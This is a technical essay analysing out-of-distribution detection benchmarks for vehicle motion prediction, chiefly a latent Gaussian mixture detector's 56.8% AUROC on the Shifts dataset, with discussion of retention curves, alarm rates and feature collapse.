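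They also deleted scenes in which the perception software reported impossible accelerations or collisions between road users. This is a sensible way to remove sensor errors, but it would also remove real crashes, and perhaps a pickup on a tow truck if the software drew their outlines as overlapping. Those are among the scenes where a warning would be most useful.

### Labels for scenes, scores for vehicles

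The labels in Shifts apply to whole scenes, but the scores apply to single road users, so Wiederer and colleagues give every road user the label of its scene. Malinin and colleagues score each vehicle that needs a forecast if its position was recorded at all 25 future time steps. The training set has 5,649,675 such vehicles, or about 14.5 per scene. The AUROC on Shifts therefore compares a random vehicle from a shifted scene with a random vehicle from an ID scene.

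AUROC can change greatly depending on whether a benchmark scores vehicles or whole scenes. Suppose there are two shifted scenes, a busy junction with 18 vehicles and a quiet road with 2. If a detector scores all 18 vehicles at the junction above every ID vehicle and the other 2 below every ID vehicle, its AUROC is 90%. If it gave each scene a single score, with the junction above every ID scene and the quiet road below every ID scene, its AUROC would be 50%.

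The published errors reveal how many of the predictions come from shifted scenes. The predictor of Wiederer and colleagues had a wADE of 1.031 metres on the ID part of the evaluation set, 1.234 metres on the shifted part and 1.072 metres on the two together. If a fraction $p$ of the predictions is shifted, then

$$1.031\,(1-p)+1.234\,p=1.072,$$

which gives $p=0.20$. So only about 20% of the predictions are shifted, against 27% of the scenes. The errors that Malinin and colleagues report for their own predictors also give 20%. For the development set they give about 12%, although 26% of its scenes are shifted.

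These shares do not affect the AUROC, but they imply that a shifted evaluation scene has only about two-thirds as many scored vehicles as a Moscow scene, and a shifted development scene less than 40% as many. Either the streets were quieter or the sensors lost sight of more vehicles. A detector could therefore gain some AUROC by responding to how busy the surroundings are rather than how unfamiliar they are. Wiederer and colleagues do not report whether their scores vary with traffic density.

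The 50,000 scenes from which the evaluation set comes also contain more vehicles tagged as stationary (433,576) than as moving forward (413,920). A parked car counts as OOD in Ann Arbor but as ID in Moscow, and a detector can distinguish the two only by the street and the traffic around them.

### What the designers expected of the labels

Malinin and colleagues expect errors to become more likely and larger as the shift grows, but they warn that splitting data into in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) may not separate good forecasts from bad ones. OATML therefore calls standard OOD detection "an inappropriate metric for the quality of uncertainty". The competition displayed each entrant's AUROC but left it out of the ranking, which rewarded accurate forecasts and uncertainty estimates that were highest where the errors were largest.

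Malinin and colleagues also meant the shift labels for analysis, not for building models. Wiederer and colleagues departed slightly from this by using the labels to choose the number of mixture components.

If some traffic in Tel Aviv is indistinguishable from traffic in Moscow, every detector will do no better than chance on it, so the highest possible AUROC on Shifts must be below 100%. Nobody knows how far below, but one could estimate it roughly by training a classifier on labelled scenes from Moscow and the evaluation cities, then testing it on streets it had not seen. If the classifier reached an AUROC of only 75%, a detector at 70% would be close to the limit. The estimate might be too high, because a classifier trained on labels could also learn irrelevant differences, such as how each city's map was drawn.

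### Road layouts, danger and missing manoeuvres

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos et al., 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, which tests driving systems on unfamiliar roads in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Filos and colleagues trained every system to imitate the simulator's autopilot in one town, then tested it on tasks called AbnormalTurns, BusyTown, Hills and Roundabouts. They could control what the simulated training town contained, so they can be more certain than the Shifts designers that a test road is new.

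CARNOVEL scores driving rather than forecasting, using the share of successful trips, the infractions per kilometre and the distance covered. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it to test an agent that receives camera images, a route and its own speed, and outputs steering, throttle and braking. When such an agent fails on a roundabout, the cause may be its vision or control rather than its prediction of other people's movements. According to the same paper, results from older versions of the simulator are not comparable because an update changed its graphics and pedestrians.

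Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, held out dangerous situations instead. They used about 170,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Serious incidents are rare in such data, so they searched for situations that could have gone wrong. They gave each road user a score that rises with, for example, hard acceleration or a short time to collision with another road user.

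Stoler and colleagues compute this score for each road user's recorded movement, and again for an imaginary version in which that road user continues along its lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moves as recorded. They keep the higher of the two scores, so a driver who brakes early for a cyclist can score highly even though nothing dangerous happened. They then combine the scores of all road users into one score per scenario, and the 20% of scenarios with the highest scores form the OOD set.

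The effect on predictors depended on the measure of error. For MTR, then the best predictor on Waymo's public ranking, the ADE of the closest predicted path was 0.72 metres on ID scenarios and 0.74 metres on OOD scenarios, and the FDE was 1.59 metres on both. But the predicted paths collided with the actual paths of other road users more than twice as often on OOD scenarios, at a rate of 0.100 against 0.044 on ID scenarios. When Stoler and colleagues split the scenarios at random, the rate hardly changed.

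MTR's forecasts may not have been worse in the dangerous (OOD) scenarios. The recorded movements also registered as collisions more often in those scenarios, at a rate of 0.017 against 0.005 in the ID scenarios, presumably because people passed closer together. MTR's paths collided about nine times as often as the recorded ones in the ID scenarios and about six times as often in the OOD scenarios. For a planner, though, the absolute number of wrong forecasts in dangerous places is probably what matters.

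A detector would have trouble with these labels for two reasons that don't apply to city labels. Danger is a matter of degree, so two nearly identical scenarios can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and get different labels. The danger score also uses the recorded future, so a scenario may be labelled OOD because of something that happens two seconds after the forecast, when the detector has already given its score.

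De Vita and colleagues created shifts by removing manoeuvres from the training data. They used Argoverse 1, which provides two seconds of past motion and three seconds of future motion for each vehicle to be forecast. They trained three HiVT predictors, one without right turns, one without left turns and one without high speeds, and tested each on the full validation set, counting the missing manoeuvre as OOD. An advantage of this method is that the label directly describes what the training data lack.

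The sorting rule is less clean than the names suggest. For every three successive positions, De Vita and colleagues take the two steps between them and compute

$$\phi_i=\Delta x_i\,\Delta y_{i+1}-\Delta y_i\,\Delta x_{i+1},$$

which is positive for a bend to the left and negative for a bend to the right. They add up these values along the trajectory. According to their description, they removed trajectories with a sum below 1 in one experiment and above −1 in another. (The text calls both experiments "turn_right", evidently a slip.) Taken literally, each rule also removes straight driving, because its sum is close to 0.

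The sum also depends on speed. For a steady turn, it is roughly the angle in radians multiplied by the square of the distance covered in one 0.1-second step. A 90-degree left turn at 10 metres per second gives about 1.6. The same turn at 5 metres per second gives about 0.4, so the rule for removing right turns would remove this left turn too. If the code follows the printed rule and positions are in metres, the predictor "without right turns" was trained on little except fast left turns.

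The speed rule removes every trajectory whose top speed exceeds the median speed in the training data. This probably removes more than half of them, so the OOD cases are mostly normal, faster city traffic. De Vita and colleagues report that training was unstable on these reduced sets and suspect that the predictors failed to converge because so many trajectories were missing. A detection score on Argoverse may therefore depend as much on a badly trained encoder as on the missing manoeuvre.

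### Several shifts in one dataset

These benchmarks differ in their data, predictors and measures of error, so their results cannot show which kind of shift is hardest. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) makes the comparison easier by splitting the same recordings in several ways. It uses about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

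Each benchmark needs two functions. A characterisation function describes every scenario, for instance by counting the bystanders in it. A splitting function uses these descriptions to select the scenarios to withhold for the test. Anyone can add another kind of shift by writing a new pair of functions, without recording new traffic.

For the background-agents benchmark, human annotators had marked which road users influenced the central vehicle in each scenario. The characterisation function counts the unmarked road users, and the 15% of scenarios with the highest counts become the test set. The safety benchmark recomputes the SafeShift score from the central vehicle's point of view and withholds the 15% of scenarios with the highest scores. For the environments benchmark, Navarro and colleagues convert each road map into a network, summarise its shape in a list of numbers and sort the maps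 into ten clusters. They withhold the clusters that are most clearly separated from the rest.

They tested four predictors built on transformers, a common type of neural network, with 1.5 million to 27 million parameters. They also tested a naive predictor that receives only the central vehicle's past motion, without the map or other road users. The table gives the change from the validation set to the test set in minimum FDE, the endpoint error of the best of six predicted paths.

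| Predictor | Random split | Background agents | Safety relevance | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |

Random splitting hardly changes the error, so the larger increases come from the choice of test scenarios. The naive predictor lowers the average increases. For the four transformers alone, they are 23.3% for background agents, 12.9% for safety relevance and 17.4% for environments. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per benchmark, so small differences between predictors may be due to chance.

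The result for background agents is the hardest to interpret. Navarro and colleagues reserve the scenarios with the most bystanders for testing, but they also mask bystanders in those scenarios and not in the training ones. A predictor trained on ordinary traffic is therefore tested on crowded places with most of the bystanders removed. The 21.1% increase could come from the kind of place, the masking or both. Collision rates fell by 22% on average in this test, perhaps because there were fewer road users to collide with.

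When the shift was in safety relevance, the collision rate rose by 26% on average, much more than the minimum final displacement error (FDE) did. This agrees with Stoler and colleagues' findings in SafeShift, though the increase is far smaller.

In the environments benchmark, the unfamiliar roads are mostly simpler than the familiar ones. The training set has dense networks of junctions, and the test set has long, straight corridors with few crossings. The naive predictor's error fell by 4.6%, as one would expect on easier roads, but the errors of all four transformers rose. The transformers were still far more accurate than the naive predictor, with final errors of 2.9 to 4.6 metres against 7.7. A scene can therefore be new to a predictor, and harder for it, without being complicated. A detector whose score rose with the complexity of the scene would generally give the familiar roads higher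 scores than the unfamiliar ones.

An OOD label also depends on the benchmark, and a scenario that counts as unfamiliar in one will usually count as familiar in another. Navarro and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of test sets as the number of scenarios in both divided by the number in either. The environments set has an overlap of 9% with each of the other two, compared with about 8% for two random sets of this size. The background agents and safety relevance sets have an overlap of only 1%.

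Navarro and colleagues measure how well predictors withstand these shifts, but they don't test a detector. One could add such a test by fitting a mixture to each trained predictor's latent features on the training scenarios, then comparing the scores of the validation and test scenarios. The AUROC should be close to 50% with the random split, which would check the procedure. The other three results would show which kinds of unfamiliarity change the latent features, without differences between datasets confounding the comparison.

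Giving each scenario one label and one score, both for the central vehicle, would make clear what the AUROC counts. The background-agents test would need a control in which the validation scenarios have their bystanders masked too, because otherwise the detector might just recognise the masking. One could also check whether the scenarios with the largest forecast errors get the highest scores. The environments benchmark would be especially useful for this check, because its roads are unfamiliar and mostly simple, and the transformers still did worse on them.

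## What the detector scored and how to read it

On the Shifts evaluation set, the latent Gaussian mixture detector reached an AUROC of 56.8%, so a randomly chosen vehicle from Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor got a higher score than a randomly chosen one from dry Moscow about 57 times in 100. That is better than every earlier system in the comparison, but close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Five scores on one predictor

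Wiederer and colleagues compared the mixture with four uncertainty estimates on the same predictor, the modified HiVT. Earlier work had used a single score both to detect shifts and to estimate uncertainty, so they tested the four in both roles.

The best of the four was the averaged trajectory confidence, at 54.6%. It comes from Malinin and colleagues, who computed it with an ensemble. Each model in the ensemble predicts paths for a vehicle, and every model then computes the log-likelihood of every path. The ensemble keeps the five paths with the highest average log-likelihood, and the uncertainty is the mean of those five averages with its sign reversed. Wiederer and colleagues had only one predictor, so they averaged over its own five paths. They don't specify which number they averaged, but it was presumably the raw values that the network converts into probabilities, because the five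 probabilities add up to 1 and their mean is always 0.2.

A spectral-normalised Gaussian process reached 52.6%. A Gaussian process gives each prediction a variance, which grows with distance from the training data and can serve as a score. Spectral normalisation limits the weights of the network that feeds the Gaussian process, which helps keep the network from mapping very different scenes close together.

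Error regression scored 52.3%, and the output likelihood came last at 50.3%. The output likelihood is the negative log-likelihood of a path under the decoder's output, and is meant to measure how certain the predictor is. For example, a predictor that expects a vehicle within half a metre of a path is more certain than one that allows for five metres. The paper does not specify which path goes into the formula. In a moving vehicle, it would have to be a predicted path, because the real path is not yet known.

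The earlier systems used their own predictors. Two came from the competition on the Shifts data. According to Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, Alexei Postnikov won the motion-prediction track, and Alexey Pustynnikov and Dmitry Eremeev came second. Postnikov's predictor processes the scene as an image and estimates its error by regression. In *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (2021), Pustynnikov and Eremeev represent the scene as a graph and add a separate network for the uncertainty, so a single pass is enough. The other four are baselines from Malinin and colleagues, who used the recurrent network that imitates recorded driving and a deep imitative model, which generates a path step by step with a normalizing flow. They ran each as a single model and as an ensemble of five.

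| Predictor | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| HiVT-based | Gaussian mixture | 56.8% |
| HiVT-based | averaged confidence | 54.6% |
| HiVT-based | Gaussian process | 52.6% |
| HiVT-based | error regression | 52.3% |
| HiVT-based | output likelihood | 50.3% |
| Competition runner-up | Gaussian process | 54.0% |
| Competition winner | error regression | 53.1% |
| Recurrent network, one model | averaged confidence | 52.8% |
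| Recurrent network, five models | averaged confidence | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model, one model | averaged confidence | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative model, five models | averaged confidence | 50.9% |

Scores built to estimate errors are, unsurprisingly, poor at detecting this shift. The HiVT-based predictor's wADE is only about a fifth higher on OOD scenes than on ID scenes, so the errors in the two groups must overlap a great deal. For example, if the errors in both groups followed exponential distributions with the reported means, using the true error of every forecast as the OOD score would give an AUROC of 1.234 / (1.234 + 1.031), or 54.5%. The real distributions will look different, but the error regression could estimate errors very well and still have an AUROC of 52.3%.

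### The claimed gains

Wiederer and colleagues report improvements over earlier work of 2.8% for OOD detection and 10.1% for uncertainty estimation. The first figure is the difference in percentage points between the mixture's AUROC of 56.8% and the 54.0% of the competition's runner-up. The second is a relative reduction in R-AUC, the area under the retention curve, which fell from 0.258 for the ensemble of five recurrent networks to 0.232 for the error regression. In relative terms, the AUROC gain would be 5.2%. Measured from the chance level of 50%, it would be 70%, because the mixture is 6.8 points above chance and the runner-up is 4.0 points above.

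The runner-up also uses both a different score and a different predictor from the mixture. A fairer comparison is with the averaged confidence on the same predictor, where the gap is 2.2 points. Likewise, the error regression's R-AUC of 0.232 is 4.9% lower than the closest result on its own predictor, which is 0.244 for the output likelihood.

Malinin and colleagues report an earlier AUROC slightly above 54.0% in an appendix. An ensemble of five recurrent networks scored 54.5% using dropout, which switches off random parts of each network during forecasting. They also calculated the confidence more cautiously, by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. The mixture's AUROC is 2.3 points higher than this system's.

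The earlier systems' developers also had little reason to aim for a high AUROC, because it did not count towards the competition's ranking. Wiederer and colleagues, however, used AUROC to choose the number of mixture components.

### How much the result could vary

Wiederer and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. Chance in the choice of test scenes is the smaller concern. If the scenes were independent, the standard error would again be about a third of a point, so 56.8% would be uncertain by about two-thirds of a point either way. Scenes from the same drive resemble each other, which would widen this range, but hardly enough to reach 50%, so the mixture does detect something.

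The effect of training a new encoder is much less clear. Wiederer and colleagues trained a second version of their predictor for the competition's error measure, which assumes a fixed spread around each predicted path. This version predicts only the paths and their probabilities, and the variance is always 1. They then fitted a new mixture to the new encoder's features, and the AUROC rose to 59.3%.

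This 2.5-point increase is larger than the mixture's lead over the averaged confidence and nearly as large as the whole claimed gain. It came from fixing the predictor's variance, which has nothing to do with unfamiliar scenes and which Wiederer and colleagues consider undesirable for forecasting. This may be because a network that can't widen its predicted spread incurs the full penalty for large errors, so its encoder learns to keep different information. But any retraining could also move the AUROC by a point or two. Training each version five times with different random starting weights would show whether the increase is just variation between runs, and whether the mixture beats the averaged confidence every time.

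The baselines of Malinin and colleagues show roughly how sensitive these numbers are. For the recurrent network alone, the AUROC on the evaluation set ranged from 50.9% to 54.5% as they varied the ensemble size, the use of dropout and the way of averaging the confidences. One ensemble of three reached 50.9% there but only 46.7% on the development set, which means it gave familiar vehicles higher scores than unfamiliar ones slightly more often than not. On this dataset, a two-point difference between methods could easily come from details that have little to do with either method.

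De Vita and colleagues describe their Shifts results as stable across repeated runs but give no intervals. They report 71.0% on the same pretrained predictor, which is too far from 56.8% for variation of this size to explain.

The choice of cities adds uncertainty that more training runs would not reduce. All the OOD vehicles come from two cities, and two-thirds of the OOD scenes come from Ann Arbor, so the results don't show how the detector would perform in a third city.

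### Retention curves

AUROC on Shifts measures how well a score separates familiar places and weather from unfamiliar ones. Wiederer and colleagues use retention curves, taken from Malinin and colleagues, to measure how well a score identifies bad forecasts.

To compute the retention curve, we replace forecasts one at a time with what the vehicle really did, starting with the most uncertain. Each replaced forecast then has zero error. The curve plots the mean error over all forecasts, including the replaced ones, against the fraction we have kept. With a good uncertainty score, we replace the forecasts with the largest errors first, so the mean error falls quickly. R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

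In this example, five forecasts have errors of 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres, which average 2 metres. With a perfect score, the forecasts would be replaced in that order, from largest error to smallest. With an imperfect score, the order might be 4, 1, 3, 0.5, 1.5. The mean error in metres then falls as follows.

| Forecasts kept | Perfect order | Less perfect order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
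| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area (R-AUC) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

We calculate the areas by joining the points with straight lines, which gives five strips, each 0.2 wide. The random order always has an area of half the mean error, here 1.00. The perfect order, which Wiederer and colleagues call the oracle, has an area above zero because even with perfect knowledge we can only correct one forecast at a time. The less perfect score closes 0.22 of the 0.36 gap between the random and perfect areas, or 61%.

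Wiederer and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure, in which they discard the uncertain forecasts and average the error over the rest. Discarding forecasts in random order would then leave the mean error unchanged on average, so the area under the curve would equal the mean error, 1.072 metres. They report 0.536 for the random order, exactly half of this, so they must have calculated the curves as Malinin and colleagues do.

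The results below are for the HiVT-based predictor, with wADE as the error. The random value for each of the ID and OOD parts is half that part's mean error.

| Score | R-AUC, ID | R-AUC, OOD | R-AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.516 | 0.617 | 0.536 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.440 |
| Averaged confidence | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.440 |
| Gaussian process | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.265 |
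| Output likelihood | 0.232 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Error regression | 0.222 | 0.272 | 0.232 |
| Oracle | not reported | not reported | 0.190 |

In finding bad forecasts, error regression covers 88% of the distance from random to perfect, and the mixture covers 28%. This ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by AUROC, since the two scores that best detect the shift are the two worst at finding bad forecasts.

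R-AUC can be misleading when we compare different predictors, because a more accurate predictor has a lower R-AUC even if its uncertainty score is no better. Malinin and colleagues warn that the measure can depend more on accuracy than on uncertainty. For example, the competition winner's system had an R-AUC of 0.455, nearly twice the 0.232 of the newer HiVT-based predictor with error regression. But the winner's wADE was 1.850 metres, so a random order would have given it an R-AUC of 0.925. Its uncertainty score reduced that by 51%, compared with 57% for the newer system. Most of the difference between the two R-AUCs therefore comes from the newer system's more accurate forecasts.

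The same check casts some doubt on the averaged confidence as a baseline. On a single recurrent network, the averaged confidence halved the random value, from 0.582 to 0.293, but on the HiVT-based predictor it only reduced it from 0.536 to 0.440. This is probably because the two versions average different things. The log-likelihood of a path under the recurrent network reflects how much spread that network predicts, whereas the raw values behind HiVT's path probabilities only show how the five paths compare with each other. If so, the output likelihood is closer to the original method than the averaged confidence on HiVT, which is a rather different score.

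### What the mixture adds to error regression

No score was good at both tasks, so Wiederer and colleagues pair the mixture with the error regression and report 56.8% and 0.232 for the pair. These are the separate results of the mixture and the regression, since the method does not combine the two.

The error regression is a three-layer network with 5,712 parameters. Wiederer and colleagues train it for 100 passes to estimate the logarithm of the wADE, with the squared difference as the loss. They use the logarithm because it narrows the range of the output, but a network trained this way estimates the average logarithm, which gives less weight to rare large errors. Suppose one vehicle has a 90% chance of an error of 0.5 metres and a 10% chance of an error of 10 metres, while another is certain to have an error of 1 metre. The first has the higher expected error, at 1.45 metres, but its average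 logarithm corresponds to an error of only 0.67 metres. An ideal error regression would therefore rank the first vehicle as safer, although a planner would probably disagree.

On the Shifts benchmark, which Wiederer and colleagues used, the error regression ranked the errors in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor almost as well as those in Moscow. Its R-AUC was 43% of the random value on ID scenes and 44% on OOD scenes. This gives little support to the obvious argument for adding the mixture, which is that a network trained on familiar traffic may estimate errors badly in unfamiliar traffic. The regression could still have underestimated all the errors in the new cities, which a ranking within those cities would not reveal, and it might fail under a larger shift.

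Perfect OOD detection would not help much with finding bad forecasts here either. A detector that scored every OOD vehicle above every ID vehicle, but ordered the vehicles within each group at random, would have an AUROC of 100%. With 20% of the predictions from OOD scenes, its retention curve would fall from 1.072 metres to about 0.82 once all the OOD forecasts had been corrected, then run straight down to zero. The area under the curve would be 0.520, only slightly below the 0.536 of a random order.

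The real mixture does much better than this, at 0.440, so it must carry information about errors within each group. It reduced the random value by 15% among ID vehicles and by 25% among OOD vehicles. Some of the OOD vehicles may be truly unfamiliar to the predictor, and the mixture may pick out a few of them, which would be more useful than recognising Ann Arbor. The mixture may also give higher scores to fast-moving vehicles, whose errors are naturally larger in metres and which may be more common among the OOD vehicles with large errors.

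The study doesn't show whether the mixture score adds any information to the error regression. The existing data could answer this. One could take all vehicles with the same estimated error, say half a metre, split them by mixture score, and compare their actual errors. If the vehicles with high mixture scores have larger errors, the mixture detects something that the error regression misses. If the errors are the same, the mixture raises the pair's AUROC from 52.3% to 56.8% but doesn't help predict which forecasts will be wrong.

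### From AUROC to alarms

Before a planner can use the detector, someone has to choose a threshold. The threshold determines what share of OOD vehicles set off the alarm and what share of ID vehicles set it off falsely. These two rates matter to the planner, and an AUROC does not determine them, but we can estimate them if we assume a shape for the score distributions.

The usual simple assumption is that the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same variance. If the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is normal with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

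$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 56.8% gives $d\approx 0.24$. The two bell curves are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and on a plot they would be hard to tell from each other.

If we accept false alarms for 5% of ID vehicles, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the ID mean, or about 1.40 above the OOD mean, and 8% of OOD vehicles exceed it. An alarm that went off at random for 5% of all vehicles would catch 5% of OOD vehicles. Catching 95% of OOD vehicles requires a threshold so low that 92% of ID vehicles also exceed it.

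The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common OOD vehicles are. They make up about 20% of the evaluation set. For every 1,000 vehicles, the alarm goes off for 16 of the 200 OOD vehicles and 40 of the 800 ID vehicles, so about 29% of the alarms are correct. Unfamiliar situations should be much rarer on the road. If 1% of vehicles are OOD, the alarm goes off for 8 of the 100 OOD vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 ID vehicles in every 10,000, so only 1.6% of the alarms are correct.

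The same calculation for other values of AUROC shows how good a detector would have to be.

| AUROC | OOD caught at 5% false alarms | ID flagged when catching 95% of OOD | Correct alarms at 5% false alarms, 20% OOD | Correct alarms at 5% false alarms, 1% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 56.8% | 8% | 92% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% | 48% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 57% | 43% | 74% | 10% |
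| 99% | 95% | 5% | 83% | 16% |

If only 1% of vehicles were OOD, five out of six alarms would be false even for a detector that caught 99% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. With events this rare, a usable detector would need a much stricter threshold.

Even a correct alarm may concern a vehicle whose forecast was perfectly good.

All of these rates assume two equal normal distributions, and the real scores may well be distributed differently. If 13.6% of the OOD vehicles scored higher than every ID vehicle and the rest were indistinguishable from ID ones, the AUROC would again be 56.8%. But the detector would be useful, because it could catch 13.6% of the OOD vehicles with no false alarms and about 18% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector could also be worse than the normal curves suggest. If 5% of the ID vehicles were so unusual that they scored higher than every OOD vehicle, an alarm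 set to a 5% false-alarm rate would catch no OOD vehicles, and the AUROC could still be 56.8%. This is plausible because the Shifts dataset deliberately includes difficult scenes from Moscow too.

Wiederer and colleagues could rule out one or the other by plotting the ROC curve, which shows the share of OOD vehicles caught at each false-alarm rate. They report only the area under the curve.

### What to report besides AUROC

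The most useful addition would be the detection rate at one or two low false-alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, along with the share of OOD cases in the test set. A reader could then calculate, as above, what share of alarms would be correct at any other frequency of OOD cases. It would also help to know whether the rates are per vehicle or per scene.

A single AUROC for the whole evaluation set hides differences between its parts. If the mixture were no better than chance in Tel Aviv, an AUROC of about 60% in Ann Arbor would produce the overall 56.8%, assuming both cities have the same number of vehicles per scene. Separate results for each city, and for dry and wet weather within each, would show which conditions bring the overall AUROC above chance.

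Every comparison needs several training runs of the predictor, each with a newly fitted mixture, and a confidence interval that accounts for how the data were collected. To compute the interval, one can draw whole drives at random with replacement, recalculate the AUROC, and repeat this a thousand times. Drawing single vehicles would make the interval too narrow, because vehicles in the same scene share a street.

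A trivial baseline, such as the vehicle's speed or the number of road users within 50 metres, would also be useful. If a simple count reached 57% without a neural network, the mixture's result would be much less impressive.

When the aim is to catch bad forecasts, R-AUC should be reported with its random and oracle values, as in Wiederer and colleagues' paper, since it means little without them. Malinin and colleagues suggest two further measures. One is taken at the point on the curve where the system would run, and they choose to reject no more than 5% of the forecasts. The other sets an acceptable error in advance, roughly a metre in their case, and measures how well the uncertainty separates acceptable forecasts from unacceptable ones. Applied to the mixture and the error regression, separately and then together, this second measure would come closest to what a planner needs. The threshold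 need not be a metre for every road user, since a one-metre error matters more for a cyclist in the next lane than for a lorry on the far side of a junction.

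## Why an unfamiliar situation can receive a high likelihood

With an AUROC of 56.8%, the latent Gaussian mixture detector evidently treated many vehicles in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor as familiar. Perhaps the encoder's input lacked the information that distinguishes these vehicles from familiar ones, or the encoder discarded it. The mixture may also have assigned high likelihoods to features that did differ. A density fitted to familiar data also has mathematical limits. Researchers have tested few of these explanations on trajectory predictors, and most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers.

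### What the encoder never receives

The encoder of Wiederer and colleagues receives no weather data, so snow can affect the score only by changing how traffic moves or by making the tracking less precise, which would make the recorded speeds and accelerations jittery. A new city can also affect the score through the shape of its roads. If traffic moves the same way on a snowy street as on a dry one and the tracking is equally good, the inputs are the same, and no density model can tell the two apart.

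Besides weather, the encoder's input omits each vehicle's yaw angle, the direction in which its body points. The Shifts data include this angle, but it is not among the seven numbers that the encoder receives for each past moment. A mismatch between orientation and movement misled Waymo's software about the towed pickup. This encoder would receive the pickup's direction of travel but not the direction in which its body pointed. Vehicle length is missing too, so an articulated bus and a small car that move identically produce identical inputs.

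However, missing information probably doesn't explain the whole result on Shifts. The lane attributes include the speed limit, and limits in Ann Arbor are in miles per hour. A limit of 25 mph is 40.2 km/h, which would be unexpected on any street in Moscow. If the maps store exact values, this number alone would almost be enough to identify the city. A detector that used it would do well on the benchmark without learning anything about how people drive in Michigan.

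Giving the encoder more inputs helps only if those inputs vary in the training data. Suppose we add a rain indicator that is 0 on dry days and 1 on wet ones, and train on dry days only. Its weights are always multiplied by zero, so the prediction loss never adjusts them, and they stay close to their random starting values. On the first wet day, the indicator would shift the latent features by an arbitrary amount, which might disturb the forecast without reliably raising the score. Comparing the rain sensor with a list of the conditions in the training data would be simpler. Yaw angle is a better new input because it varies in every drive.

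### Different scenes, same features

The encoder may map an unfamiliar scene to nearly the same 128 numbers as a familiar one even if the inputs differ, which is called feature collapse. Wiederer and colleagues train the encoder only to help the decoder predict positions, so training does not reward keeping a difference that does not improve the forecasts on the training data. A predictor trained without roundabouts might encode a car on one as a car in a gentle bend. If the two latent vectors are equal, any density gives them the same score.

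Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the OOD class. The network reached 95% accuracy on its three classes, but that task did not require the features that separate dogs from cats. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's feature space, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

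Li and colleagues also measured how much information about novelty the features of networks trained on ImageNet retain. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which a real detector would not have, and tested it on other images. It could not separate the two groups cleanly when the OOD images were similar to the ID images. Even for the largest network they tested, the AUROC was more than 5% below its maximum. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses these features, which is a little too strong because their classifier was linear. If the ID features formed a ball and the OOD features a shell around it, no linear classifier could separate them, but the Mahalanobis distance could do so perfectly.

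The evidence is weaker for trajectory predictors. De Vita and colleagues applied kernel density estimation to the latent features of their three Argoverse predictors. This method detected the missing right turns with an AUROC of 56.1%, the missing left turns with 55.2% and the missing high speeds with 70.8%. We would expect these scores if the encoders kept information about speed but lost much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar turns. But the predictors may not have trained properly on the reduced data, and kernel density estimation is unreliable in 128 dimensions, so collapse is only one possible explanation.

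De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% on Shifts with a gradient-based score, but this result also leaves open whether the latent features contain the information that separates the cities. Their score uses the same pretrained encoder and compares a forecast with recorded motion that the encoder has not processed, so the information could come from that comparison instead.

Collapse is harmless if traffic behaves the same way in both scenes, but dangerous if the vehicles' futures differ, as they might for the car on the roundabout. The decoder uses the same features, so it would produce the forecast for the bend, and the mixture would give the roundabout scene a high likelihood.

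One proposed remedy is an encoder that roughly preserves distances. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the encoder $f$ should satisfy

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\;\le\;b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the features a long way. A common way to get both is to build the network from layers that add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, and to limit the weights so that $g$ changes by at most a fraction $c$ of any change in $x$. Each layer then multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.5$ and four layers, the total factor lies between 0.06 and 5.1. The guarantee is loose, but it does rule out a factor of zero.

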